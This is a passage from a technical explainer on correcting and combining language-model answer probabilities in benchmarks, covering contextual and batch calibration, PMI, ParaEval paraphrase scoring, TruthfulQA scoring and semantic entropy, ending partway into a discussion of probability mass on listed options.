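In many tasks, such as labeling film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", the possible answers are the same for every item. An evaluator can then measure once how strongly the model leans toward each label and correct every item by the same factors. *Contextual calibration* does this with a *content-free prompt*, which replaces the real input with an uninformative string such as "N/A".

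Zhao, Wallace and colleagues proposed the method in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) after finding that GPT-3's accuracy depended heavily on the solved examples in the prompt. Reordering four solved film reviews from SST-2 could change the 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 54.3 to 93.4 percent.

They traced this to three biases. *Majority label bias* favors labels that are frequent among the solved examples. *Recency bias* favors labels near the end of the prompt and can outweigh majority label bias. When one negative review followed three positive ones, the model labeled nearly 90 percent of new reviews negative, although only half of them were. *Common token bias* favors words that are common in the training text. On DBPedia, a test with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

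Together these biases usually caused a simple shift in the model's answer probabilities. With one prompt, the model gave "Positive" too high a probability on most reviews. It could still tell positive reviews from negative ones, and its accuracy reached 94 percent when the threshold for counting a review as positive was raised from 0.50 to 0.68.

### How the correction works

The evaluator keeps the solved examples, puts "N/A" where the new review would go, and reads off the probabilities of the labels. Ideally they would be equal, since there is no review to judge. With one of Zhao and colleagues' prompts, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8 percent. The evaluator then divides each label's probability on a real review by its probability on the content-free prompt, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With *c* as the content-free prompt:

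$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)\,/\,P(y \mid c)}{\sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x)\,/\,P(y' \mid c)}$$

Here is an invented example:

| Label | Content-free prompt | Review | Ratio | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Negative | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.33 | 0.61 |

The verdict changes from positive to negative because the review made "Positive" less probable than "N/A" did. With two labels, the correction only moves the threshold, so a review must now score above 0.7 to count as positive. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a family of calibration methods as differing, in the two-label case, only in the threshold a score must exceed.

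Zhao and colleagues' printed formula applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores before rescaling them. Dividing the scores by their sum gives the same top label but different probabilities. If the content-free prompt is already balanced and a review's top label has probability 0.99, dividing by the sum leaves it at 0.99, while the printed formula lowers it to 0.88. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) divides and renormalizes, which is safer for anyone who uses the probabilities.

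"Calibration" here means correcting for a baseline, like zeroing a scale before weighing something. It doesn't guarantee that answers with a corrected probability of 0.61 are right 61 percent of the time.

### Results with GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and on three sizes of GPT-3. They used six classification tasks, one test of factual recall and four tasks of extracting information from a sentence, with up to eight solved examples. They averaged the probabilities from three content-free inputs: "N/A", a mask placeholder and an empty string. These are some of the results for the largest GPT-3 model:

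| Benchmark | Solved examples | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia (topic) | 0 | 22.0% | 59.7% |
| AG News (topic) | 0 | 43.9% | 73.9% |
| AG News | 4 | 61.0% | 85.9% |
| TREC (question type) | 1 | 57.7% | 75.7% |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 8 | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 8 | 95.6% | 95.3% |

The paper reports a maximum gain of 30 points, although the gain on DBPedia is nearly 38. Calibration also made accuracy less dependent on the choice of examples. On AG News with four examples, the standard deviation across example sets fell from 10.9 to 1.3 points. Calibration had little to correct where the model already did well, as on SST-2 with eight examples.

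### The same ranking as PMI

In logs, the corrected score of a label is log P(*y* | *x*) − log P(*y* | *c*), minus a constant that is the same for every label. Without the constant, this is domain-conditional PMI with the content-free prompt as its generic prompt. The two methods therefore always choose the same label if they use the same set of labels and the same denominator. In the film review example, the PMI scores are −0.15 for "Positive" and 0.29 for "Negative", so "Negative" again comes first.

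In practice, PMI divides by an answer's probability after a generic prompt such as "the answer is:", which contains no solved examples. This can measure common token bias but not a preference for the most frequent or most recent label. Contextual calibration keeps the examples in its content-free prompt, so it can measure all three biases. It also takes less computation for classification, because one set of measurements works for every item with the same labels and examples, whereas PMI on an ordinary multiple-choice test needs a new prior for each new option. The calibrated scores sum to 1, but each is still only a share among the labels.

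Holtzman and colleagues compared the two methods on five benchmarks without solved examples. For contextual calibration they used the accuracies that Zhao and colleagues had reported. The results for the largest GPT-3 model look different once each method has its own uncorrected baseline beside it:

| Benchmark | Raw, PMI experiments | PMI | Raw, calibration experiments | Contextual calibration |
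|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 63.6% | 71.4% | 71.6% | 75.8% |
| RTE | 56.0% | 64.3% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| CB (like RTE, with three labels) | 48.2% | 50.0% | 30.4% | 48.2% |
| AG News | 75.4% | 74.7% | 43.9% | 73.9% |
| TREC | 47.2% | 58.4% | 47.4% | 57.4% |

PMI has the higher final accuracy on four of the five datasets. But on AG News the two raw baselines are more than 31 points apart, so the experiments can't have used equivalent prompts. Contextual calibration gained 30 points there and PMI lost 0.7, yet they ended up within a point of each other. On SST-2, calibration finished ahead although PMI gained more. A fair comparison would use the same main prompt for both methods and vary only the denominator, the only part of the ranking rule that differs.

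### Is "N/A" free of content?

Different content-free strings give different corrections, so they are not all equally uninformative to the model. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on SST-2 with one solved example, raw accuracy was 66.5 percent. Calibrating with the word "the" raised it to 69.1 percent, "N/A" to 74.2, and a string of random letters to 79.3. The best string also depended on the task. "abc" was among the better choices on SST-2 and the worst on AG News, though every string they tried beat raw scoring on both.

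A model can also associate "N/A" with a particular label. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found that calibrating GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, with "N/A" shifted its predictions toward "positive" on three sentiment benchmarks. One would expect this if the model treats "N/A" as a slightly negative review, because the correction then divides the probability of "positive" by too small a number. Calibrating with random English words did not have this effect.

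Tasks that compare two texts are even harder to calibrate this way. QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and its content-free prompt replaces both the sentence and the question with "N/A". In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) suggest that a model may treat the two identical strings as a match, which would bias the baseline toward "entailment", the label for a match. Contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S on QNLI from 81.2 to 56.9 percent, not far above guessing.

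Calibration clearly did harm here, but the explanation only partly fits. Dividing by an inflated score for "entailment" should push real pairs away from that label, yet the paper reports that calibrated predictions leaned toward it. The effect also varied by model, and the larger PaLM 2-L improved from 64.7 to 69.7 percent with calibration.

### Should the labels come out equal?

Even with a perfectly uninformative string, equal probabilities are the right baseline only if the labels are equally common in the data. With no review to judge, a good classifier should fall back on the frequency of each label. If π(*y*) is that frequency, the correction becomes

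$$q(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y) \times \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid c)}$$

Contextual calibration is the special case in which every π(*y*) is the same. Suppose instead that 80 percent of the reviews in the invented example are positive. Weighting the two ratios, 0.86 and 1.33, by 0.8 and 0.2 and then normalizing gives "Positive" a score of 0.72, so the prediction changes back to "Positive".

Benchmarks often have balanced labels, so the assumption that all labels are equally common tends to hold where researchers test the method. The method would do badly in a moderation system where one post in a hundred breaks the rules. Majority label bias may also be partly justified. If the solved examples are a random sample of the data, their labels are some evidence of how common each label is, and the correction discards that evidence. This justification doesn't apply to recency bias, because the order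 of the examples is arbitrary.

### Better estimates of the baseline

Fei and colleagues kept the division but replaced "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts. On a collection of tweets, about half of them hateful, GPT-J gave "neutral" and "hate" about equal probability when the input was a string of random English words. When the random words came from the tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95. This bias comes from the task's vocabulary, so "N/A" can't reveal it.

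Their method, *domain-context calibration*, therefore draws random words from the unlabeled test texts until the string is as long as an average text. It averages the label probabilities over 20 such strings and divides by the result. The following figures are averages over three tweet datasets, in macro-F1, a measure that gives each label equal weight and so penalizes a model for choosing the same one every time:

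| Model | Solved examples | Raw | "N/A" and similar strings | Random words from the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0 | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J | 8 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3 (175B) | 0 | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3 (175B) | 8 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |

Fei and colleagues chose these datasets because their vocabulary strongly biases the model, so gains on other datasets were often smaller. Random words are also a poor substitute for a pair of related texts. On QNLI, domain-context calibration lowered PaLM 2-S's accuracy to 65.6 percent.

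Zhou and colleagues avoided artificial inputs altogether. Their *batch calibration* takes a batch of real, unlabeled inputs, averages each label's log-probability over the batch, and subtracts that average from the label's log-probability on every item. About ten inputs were enough for good results. They tested it with one solved example per label on 13 benchmarks:

| Model and benchmark | Raw | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch |
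|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, SST-2 | 93.6% | 95.5% | 94.3% | 95.4% |
| PaLM 2-S, QNLI | 81.2% | 56.9% | 65.6% | 82.5% |
| PaLM 2-S, average of 13 | 66.2% | 62.4% | 65.0% | 74.4% |
| PaLM 2-L, average of 13 | 75.2% | 77.8% | 76.9% | 81.1% |

Batch calibration is clearly better on average. Zhou and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms raw scoring, but this is slightly overstated, because PaLM 2-L scored between 1.6 and 3 points lower with it on three of the benchmarks.

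Batch calibration still depends on the mix of labels in the batch. If a model gives four positive reviews probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 for "Positive", subtracting the batch averages moves the threshold to about 0.86, and the last two reviews are classified as negative. In another batch, the same two might be classified as positive. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) warns that the method lowers accuracy when the label mix is extreme. The system it describes removes only part of the estimated prior, by raising it to the power of 0.75 before dividing by it.

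### Calibrating with balanced examples

A small set of labeled questions solves the problem of the unknown mix of correct labels. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) took 100 questions, with equal numbers for each correct label, and averaged each label's log-probability over them. They then subtracted these averages from the labels' log-probabilities on all remaining questions. They added the probabilities of "Yes" with and without a leading space so that they didn't have to choose between the two tokens.

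They tested 12 Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 models on yes-or-no questions, on judging whether one text implies another, and on lettered questions from MMLU. For Llama 3.1 8B, the base model, they also ran the two older methods. The last three columns give the change in accuracy, in points:

| Test | Raw | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI (reading, yes or no) | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
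| Arithmetic (yes or no) | 74.2% | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
| SNLI (does one text imply another?) | 49.0% | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| MMLU, humanities | 52.5% | −10.0 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| MMLU, social science | 69.7% | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

No method performed best in every case. Before calibration, the model spread its answers to the social science questions almost evenly over the four letters. After contextual calibration, about 39 percent of its answers would have had to change letter to make the spread even. The letters the model favored when given no question were evidently a poor guide to the letters it favored on real questions.

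Batch calibration came close to RBCorr without using any labels. The balanced test sets help explain this, because the average over a balanced batch estimates the same quantity as RBCorr. RBCorr's advantage should be larger on data where one label dominates, which these experiments don't cover. Instruction-tuned models gained less. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, RBCorr's largest improvement was 5.8 points, and its effect on MMLU was close to zero.

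Bhatt and Ivanova also tried reusing corrections. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80 percent of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. Corrections moved to another dataset succeeded in 22 percent of cases, and those moved to another model or another prompt format in only 10 percent. An evaluator therefore has to measure the bias again for each combination of model, dataset and prompt.

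RBCorr scores one token per label, and longer labels cause further problems. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared calibration methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Domain-context and batch calibration usually beat the original method when label length had little effect, but did poorly on tests with a strong bias from multi-token labels. Contextual calibration with length normalization did best on those tests.

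### Why calibration can't recover missing paraphrases

With a fixed set of labels, calibration can cancel some surface-form competition. Like PMI, it requires each label's share of the probability for its meaning to be the same in both contexts, which here are the real input and the content-free prompt. An enthusiastic review may change those shares by shifting probability from "Positive" to "Excellent", which a content-free input such as "N/A" would not do.

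Open-ended questions have no fixed set of labels to calibrate over, as *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out. Zhao and colleagues worked around this by treating each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary as a possible label for the answer's first token. For their test of factual recall, they replaced the subject of each statement with a placeholder, as in "N/A was born in". With calibration, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 23.5 to 30.1 percent without solved examples, but fell from 63.8 to 63.6 percent with eight.

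Calibration against a content-free prompt reduces the advantage of common words, but it still treats each token as a separate answer. Suppose a question asks which piece of furniture seats three people, and a model gives "bench" a probability of 0.32, "sofa" 0.30 and "couch" 0.28. If the model gives each word 0.01 when "N/A" replaces the question, the ratios are 32, 30 and 28, and "bench" stays first, although "sofa" and "couch" together hold 0.58. Replacing "N/A" with random words or a batch average would change the three divisors, but it wouldn't add the probability of "couch" to that of "sofa".

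## Can the probabilities of several wordings be combined?

To count the probability of "couch" toward "sofa", an evaluator has to score both words and combine the results. The natural rule is to add the two probabilities, because no answer can begin with both words. The evaluator could also keep only the highest-scoring wording of each option, or average over its wordings. In the furniture example, adding puts the sofa first with 0.58, while keeping only the highest-scoring wording leaves "bench" ahead by 0.32 to 0.30.

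### Sum, maximum and mean

The rules agree when one answer is far ahead. This table applies them to the invented question about the most populous nation in North America, with four wordings for the United States and two for Canada:

| Rule | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Maximum | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Mean probability | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| Mean log-probability | −2.16 | −3.91 |

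Every rule picks the United States, even if the test itself lists only "U.S. of A.", which lost to "Canada" under raw scoring.

The sum of the wordings' probabilities is at least as large as the maximum, and at most the maximum times the number of wordings. With six wordings per option, the sum and the maximum can therefore rank two options differently only if the probabilities of their most likely wordings are within a factor of six of each other.

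Wordings that hardly anyone would use lower an answer's mean log-probability, so the mean depends heavily on who wrote the paraphrases. Suppose the evaluator adds two clumsy names for the United States, each with a probability of 0.0001. The sum rises to 0.6002 and the maximum stays at 0.25, but the mean log-probability drops to −4.51, so Canada ranks first.

A sum over known wordings is a lower bound on the probability of the answer class, because a missing wording could only add to the sum. A lower bound can be enough to rank the answers, as in the ecology question. The United States has at least 0.60, which leaves at most 0.40 for Canada, so no further name for Canada could change the ranking. But if the known wordings of two answers summed to 0.20 and 0.15, the remaining 0.65 could easily include enough unlisted wordings of the second answer to put it ahead.

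Listing more wordings for one answer than for another can also bias the comparison. Suppose two answers are equally probable, and each has ten wordings with a probability of 0.03 apiece. An evaluator who lists six wordings for the first and two for the second gets sums of 0.18 and 0.06. Using the most probable wording instead of the sum gives a tie here, but when wordings differ in probability, a longer list is more likely to include a highly probable one. Listing the same number of wordings for every answer helps, though five wordings may cover nearly all of one answer's probability and very little of another's.

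### ParaEval

In June 2026, Janeiro and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested the maximum rule under the name ParaEval. They wanted to compare models trained on the same facts in different wording. They translated a collection of educational web pages into Spanish with an open OpenAI model, then trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on each version. Each language had its own tokenizer, and both averaged about five characters per token. They tested the English models in English and the Spanish models on the same tests in Spanish. If the translation kept all the content, any difference in scores should come from the measurement.

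For each option, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote up to five paraphrases, including a short one and a long one. A program removed duplicates, along with any paraphrase that matched a wording of another option. With *W* as the set of wordings that remained, including the original, the option's score was

$$\text{score}(\text{option}) = \max_{z \,\in\, W} \log P(z \mid x)$$

The model's answer was the option with the highest score. These are some of the results, with the gap as English minus Spanish accuracy in points:

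| Benchmark, model size | English, raw | English, ParaEval | Spanish, raw | Spanish, ParaEval | Gap, raw | Gap, ParaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, 1B | 72.3% | 70.5% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 2.30 | 0.28 |
| ARC-Challenge, 3B | 46.9% | 48.3% | 45.1% | 47.8% | 1.88 | 0.51 |
| MMLU, 3B | 37.3% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.8% | 3.80 | 0.52 |
| HellaSwag, 1B | 44.4% | 41.3% | 43.6% | 41.5% | 0.82 | −0.16 |
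| HellaSwag, 8B | 54.6% | 51.6% | 53.0% | 51.1% | 1.60 | 0.50 |

ParaEval narrowed the gap between the original models and those trained on back-translated text in all 12 combinations of four benchmarks and three model sizes, although the two larger pairs had almost no gap on ARC-Easy to begin with. For the one-billion-parameter English models, the gap on ARC-Easy fell from 2.3 points to 0.1. On HellaSwag, the original model had led by 4.4 points, but with ParaEval the back-translated model led by 1.3.

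ParaEval doesn't generally raise accuracy. On HellaSwag, it lowered the English models' accuracy by about 3 points at every size. On ARC-Easy, it corrected 102 of the smallest English model's answers but made 149 correct ones wrong. Janeiro and colleagues explain that awkward phrasing had made some wrong options easy to dismiss. In a genetics question, a wrong option about genes that disappear and reappear in later generations had a raw score of −30.3, but its paraphrase "Genes can skip generations" scored −12.7 and beat the correct answer.

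Standard corrections did not close the gap. On ARC-Easy, without solved examples, the smallest English model led by 5.3 points with raw scores, 5.9 with per-character scores, 8.0 with per-token scores, and 4.4 with each answer's prior log-probability subtracted. When the two models wrote out their answers instead, they scored 33.1 and 33.2 percent.

That comparison overstates the effect of answer phrasing, because the written test also included five solved examples in the model's own language. Translating the words "Question" and "Answer" in the prompt into Spanish reduced the raw gap from 5.3 to 4.0 points, and adding five solved examples reduced it to 1.8. Paraphrases then took it to −0.3. These prompt changes therefore closed more of the gap than the paraphrases did.

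Janeiro and colleagues also tried the other two rules. On ARC-Challenge, the gap between the eight-billion-parameter models was 0.5 points with the maximum, 1.1 with the sum and 4.1 with the mean log-probability. They prefer the maximum because they want to know whether a model gives the fact a high probability in at least one wording. They write that an average or a sum would measure whether the model does so in every wording. This is true of the average, but one probable wording is enough to make a sum large. The sum was also slightly more accurate than the maximum for the English models on ARC at all three sizes.

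The effect is smaller in larger models. Janeiro and colleagues tested four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, and ParaEval reduced the gap between English and Spanish in all 15 comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. For Qwen2.5 72B on MMLU, the gap fell from 7.3 to 4.1 points, and for Llama 3.1 70B on ARC-Challenge, from 7.3 to 6.3. These models' training data did not have the same content in both languages, so part of the remaining gap may be a real difference in what they learned in each language.

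ParaEval roughly triples the text the model must process. Evaluation time on eight GPUs rose from 23 to 55 seconds for the eight-billion-parameter models.

### Does ParaEval isolate phrasing?

Janeiro and colleagues also ran a version that used the highest-scoring paraphrase for the correct answer only. Accuracy on ARC-Easy rose from 72.3 to 79.9 percent for the smallest English model, which they take as confirmation that many errors are phrasing mismatches. But accuracy can't fall in this test, because the best of six scores is never lower than the first.

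This effect can be large even for a model whose scores are pure noise. With one wording for each of four options, such a model gets 25 percent right. If the correct option has six wordings and the wrong ones have one each, the highest of the nine scores belongs to the correct option six times out of nine, so the model gets 67 percent right without any knowledge. The smallest English model's accuracy on MMLU rose from 33.3 to 62.5 percent in this way.

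ParaEval answers this objection by giving every option its best wording. On MMLU, that brings the smallest model back down to 34.0 percent, so nearly all of the 29-point gain came from selection. Janeiro and colleagues warn that paraphrasing only the correct answer inflates accuracy. Their own procedure still has a small asymmetry, because Claude first answered each question in its own words, and they added its correct answers to the correct option's list of wordings but had no equivalent step for wrong options.

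The maximum of raw scores also tends to favor short paraphrases. Janeiro and colleagues checked whether ParaEval simply picks the shortest option. It picked the shortest on 33.8 percent of English questions, the same share as ordinary raw scoring. Always picking the shortest would get only about 25 percent right. In about a quarter of the English cases where a right answer turned wrong, the winning wrong option was at least as long as the best wording of the correct one.

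In the other three quarters, it was shorter. For example, the correct answer to a question about motion, "the direction of the motion", scored −7.2. The wrong option "the amount of distance traveled during motion" scored −20.8, but its paraphrase "distance traveled" scored −4.4 and won. Janeiro and colleagues write that the pattern persists under per-character scoring, with English accuracy falling slightly and Spanish accuracy rising. But in their results for five solved examples, accuracy fell by 4.5 points in English and 2.8 in Spanish, and the gap shrank only from 4.3 points to 2.5. So the gap almost disappears only with raw scores.

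Paraphrases may also shrink the gap by adding noise, since two models that guess at random have no gap, but this can explain only a small part of the result. On HellaSwag, the smallest English model's lead over guessing shrank by about a sixth, which would reduce the gap from 0.82 to 0.69 and could not push it below zero.

The choice of paraphraser matters more. Janeiro and colleagues repeated the tests with paraphrases from GPT-5 and Gemini and report the same trend. The results look similar on ARC-Challenge, but on HellaSwag, Gemini's paraphrases left the gap at 0.8 for the smallest models and only reduced it from 1.6 to 1.5 for the largest. GPT-5's did little better. English accuracy hardly fell with Gemini's paraphrases either. Human checks of the paraphrases were also very limited, with two annotators judging 20 per language. They accepted 19 in English and all 20 in Spanish.

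The design depends on the translation, which three language models rated on 500 random documents. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average was 4.5 for meaning and 4.4 for completeness. These ratings are good, but some facts may still have been lost, and two models may also learn the same facts unequally well. On TriviaQA, where the models write their answers, the English models still led by 4.4 points at the smallest size and 6.6 at the middle one, even after Janeiro and colleagues had added more reference answers. They attribute these gaps to reference answers that were still missing, and the gaps fell below 2 points when language models judged the answers.

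If the true difference in knowledge were 1 point, a method that reduced the gap to zero would overcorrect. The experiments are therefore good evidence that answer phrasing contributes to the gap, but weaker evidence that the models' knowledge is equal.

### Several reference answers in TruthfulQA

Adding probabilities over a list of answers is older than ParaEval. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. Each question has several true and several false reference answers. For the multiple-choice version, the evaluator computes the probability of each one separately, and the question's score is the true answers' share of the total:

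$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{\text{true answers}} P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{\text{true answers}} P(y \mid x) + \sum_{\text{false answers}} P(y \mid x)}$$

None of the models tested did significantly better on this than random guessing, and larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones. The result was the same when the models wrote their own answers, so the scoring rule didn't cause it.

The score still depends on how many reference answers each side has. Suppose three true answers have a probability of 0.01 each and one false answer has 0.02. The score is 0.03/0.05, or 0.60. If the list also includes two paraphrases of the false answer, each with 0.02, the score drops to 0.33 for the same model. The true answers can also differ in meaning, so the sum of their probabilities is not the probability of a single answer class.

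Later papers call this score MC2, but they don't all compute it the same way. *TruthFlow* (2025) and *No One Size Fits All* (2026) define it as the true answers' share of the probability. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) defines it as the percentage of questions on which the true answers have more probability than the false ones. If the true answers' shares on three questions are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, the first definition gives an average of 40 percent and the second gives 67 percent.

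In another version, MC1, each question has one true answer and several false ones, and the model has to score the true one highest. Many of the false answers are paraphrases of each other, because the references were originally meant to cover the different ways a model might phrase a written answer. This became a problem when evaluators started putting all the options in the prompt, because a model could then find the true answer by picking the option least like the others.

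In 2025, the benchmark's creators released a binary version to prevent this, with one true and one false answer per question, as similar in format and length as possible. They found that models performed similarly on the old and new versions, and concluded that past results were probably valid. They also noted that nearly all models did better with two options than with the longer list, so the extra options did not seem to be giving the answer away. The higher scores are weak evidence for this, because guessing alone gets half of the binary questions right.

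### Sampling wordings from the model

An evaluator can also have the model generate the wordings. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues sampled several answers to a question, grouped those with the same meaning, and estimated the probability of each group. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed the method further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

The simplest estimate is the fraction of samples in each group. In the North American example, about six in ten samples should name the United States in some form. Unlike a sum over a prepared list, this fraction doesn't systematically leave out rare wordings, because a sample counts towards its group however it is worded. The estimate requires sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues instead excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which shifts some probability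 towards common answers.

The other estimate uses the probabilities of the sampled strings. The evaluator adds them up within each group and divides each sum by the total for all groups. The result is each group's share of the sampled strings' total probability, so it does not account for strings that were not sampled.

Adding the probabilities of repeated samples gives frequent strings too much weight. In the earlier example, "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Suppose ten samples contain them five times, four times and once. London gets 10 percent whether the evaluator counts samples or adds the probability of each distinct string once. But if the evaluator adds the probabilities of all ten samples, London gets only about 2 percent, because a frequent string then counts for both its frequency and its probability. The formulas in *Semantic Energy* (2025) and *Embedding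 Semantic Entropy* (2026) normalize over all sampled responses, so anyone who applies them should remove duplicates first.

Researchers mostly use these estimates to predict when a model is wrong. *Semantic entropy* measures how widely the probability is spread over different meanings:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{\text{groups}} P(\text{group} \mid x)\, \log P(\text{group} \mid x)$$

The entropy over meanings is zero if every answer means the same thing. In the Paris example, the entropy is 0.94 over the three strings and 0.33 over the two meanings. The estimator that Kuhn and colleagues printed in 2023 averages the negative log-probabilities of the meanings with equal weight, which gives 1.20 here. The 2024 version weights each meaning by its estimated probability, as the definition requires.

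Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and tested 30 combinations of models and tasks. Semantic entropy distinguished wrong answers from correct ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Length-normalized entropy over exact strings reached 0.69. Counting samples worked about as well as using their probabilities, so the method also works for models whose developers don't release token probabilities.

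A wrong answer can have low semantic entropy. If a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it every time, all its answers fall into one group and the entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only errors that vary from sample to sample.

Ten samples are also too few to rank unlikely options. Canada, with a probability of 0.05, would be missing from all ten about 60 percent of the time. In the ecology question, an evaluator would need about 70 samples to expect one exact match for "parasite-host". Scoring a prepared list of wordings takes much less computation for such options, though it can miss part of their probability.

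### Missing meanings and wrong groups

When samples miss some of the possible meanings, the estimated entropy tends to be too low. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* borrows a solution from ecologists, who have to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If *k* groups appear among *n* samples, and *f* of them appear only once, the estimated number of meanings is

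$$\frac{k \, n}{n - f}$$

Suppose ten samples name the United States six times, Canada twice, and Mexico and Greenland once each. The estimate is 4 × 10/8, or five meanings, so the samples probably missed one. The formula divides by zero if every sample has a different meaning, so the paper combines it with a second estimate based on how strongly the answers imply one another.

With ten samples, this correction brought the entropy closer to a reference value based on 100 samples in all 20 combinations of five models and four datasets. It reduced the mean squared error by about a third to two-thirds. Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, combined the same two kinds of evidence differently. Their method's advantage over earlier ones was largest with very few samples and shrank as the number grew.

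Drawing more samples doesn't fix errors in grouping them. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998" to a question about when a British broadcaster launched its digital service. The method put these answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

Checking every pair among ten answers takes 45 comparisons, or 90 if the test for implication runs in both directions. Kuhn and colleagues save time by comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group. This assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) notes that a language model's judgments may not follow this rule. It puts all answers linked by a chain of matches into one group, so the order of comparison doesn't affect the result. But one mistaken match can merge two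 large groups. If a judge matches "whirlpool bath" with "bathtub" and "bathtub" with "sink", all three go into one group.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* replaces the test for implication with a comparison of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each answer's meaning. It groups answers whose embeddings are close. This takes less compute, because a program processes each answer only once. However, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) found in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that a general-purpose embedding model poorly distinguishes answers that differ only in the key fact. For pairs such as "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid", it gave an average similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical.

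The usual implication models had the opposite problem. They gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence. This score is not typical of all pairs, since Hoche and colleagues chose these for their difference in length, and Kuhn and colleagues' grouping matched human labels more than 90 percent of the time. But length can still affect the results after an evaluator stops scoring exact strings.

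Hoche and colleagues trained their own embedding model to solve both problems. It reads each answer together with the question, in a single pass. For training data, they sampled answers from Llama 3.1 8B and had another model mark them as correct or incorrect. The embedding model learned to place correct answers to the same question close together and incorrect ones further away. Using it in existing methods improved 120 of 126 results, and the best version had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest earlier method.

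Their training data rests on the assumption that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. This holds when the question asks for the capital of France. But "bathtub" and "swimming pool" are both correct answers to the question of what to use to submerge yourself in water, and training on such questions would teach the embedding model to treat them as the same answer.

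## Does showing the model the options remove the competition?

Combining several wordings takes extra computation, and someone has to write them. A simpler remedy is to list the options in the prompt. A model that would otherwise answer "bathtub" can then copy the expected wording, "whirlpool bath", from the prompt, so the probability it would have given to "bathtub" can move to "whirlpool bath".

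The lettered format goes further by replacing each option's text with a single token. A letter has few paraphrases, though the model might still write "(B)", write out the option in full, or leave out the space before the letter.

### Probability mass on the options

To measure how well this works, Wiegreffe and colleagues add up the probabilities of the listed strings. The total is the *probability mass on the options*:

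$$M = \sum_{\text{options}} P(\text{listed wording} \mid x)$$

The amount of competition is the total probability of the answer classes minus *M*, the total probability of their listed wordings. If the classes don't overlap, their total probability is at most 1, so competition can't exceed 1 − *M*. It may be much smaller, because some of the remaining probability belongs to text that expresses none of the options.

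This gives a test for a single question. Suppose a model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. In the worst case for the leader, all of that 0.10 belongs to other wordings of "puddle". The puddle would then have 0.45 in total, still less than 0.55. In general, competition can't change the winner if

$$1 - M < P(\text{top option}) - P(\text{second option})$$

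Here 0.10 is less than the gap of 0.20, so competition cannot have changed which option wins. In the invented question about the most populous nation in North America, "Canada" has a probability of 0.04 and "U.S. of A." has 0.03. The probability outside the options is 0.93, which is more than the gap of 0.01, so the bound does not guarantee the ranking, which is in fact wrong.

A ranking can also be right when the test fails. If the list contains "United States" instead, with a probability of 0.25, the outside probability is 0.71 and the gap is 0.21. The test still fails, although "United States" correctly ranks first. The gap cannot exceed *M*, so the test can succeed only if the options hold more than half of the probability, which they rarely do in the cloze format.

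The bound also requires that no option begin with another option. Wiegreffe and colleagues found violations in 24 of 1,140 MMLU questions, 5 of 500 CommonsenseQA questions and none of 500 OpenBookQA questions.

### Does more mass mean more correct answers?

They tested six models on these three sets of questions. The three base models were OPT 30B and two versions of GPT-3, curie (about 7 billion parameters) and davinci (about 175 billion). The other three, FLAN-T5 XXL, davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003, had further training to follow instructions. The prompts gave the question alone, with a plain list of the options, or with lettered options. Each prompt also included zero, one, two, four or eight solved examples.

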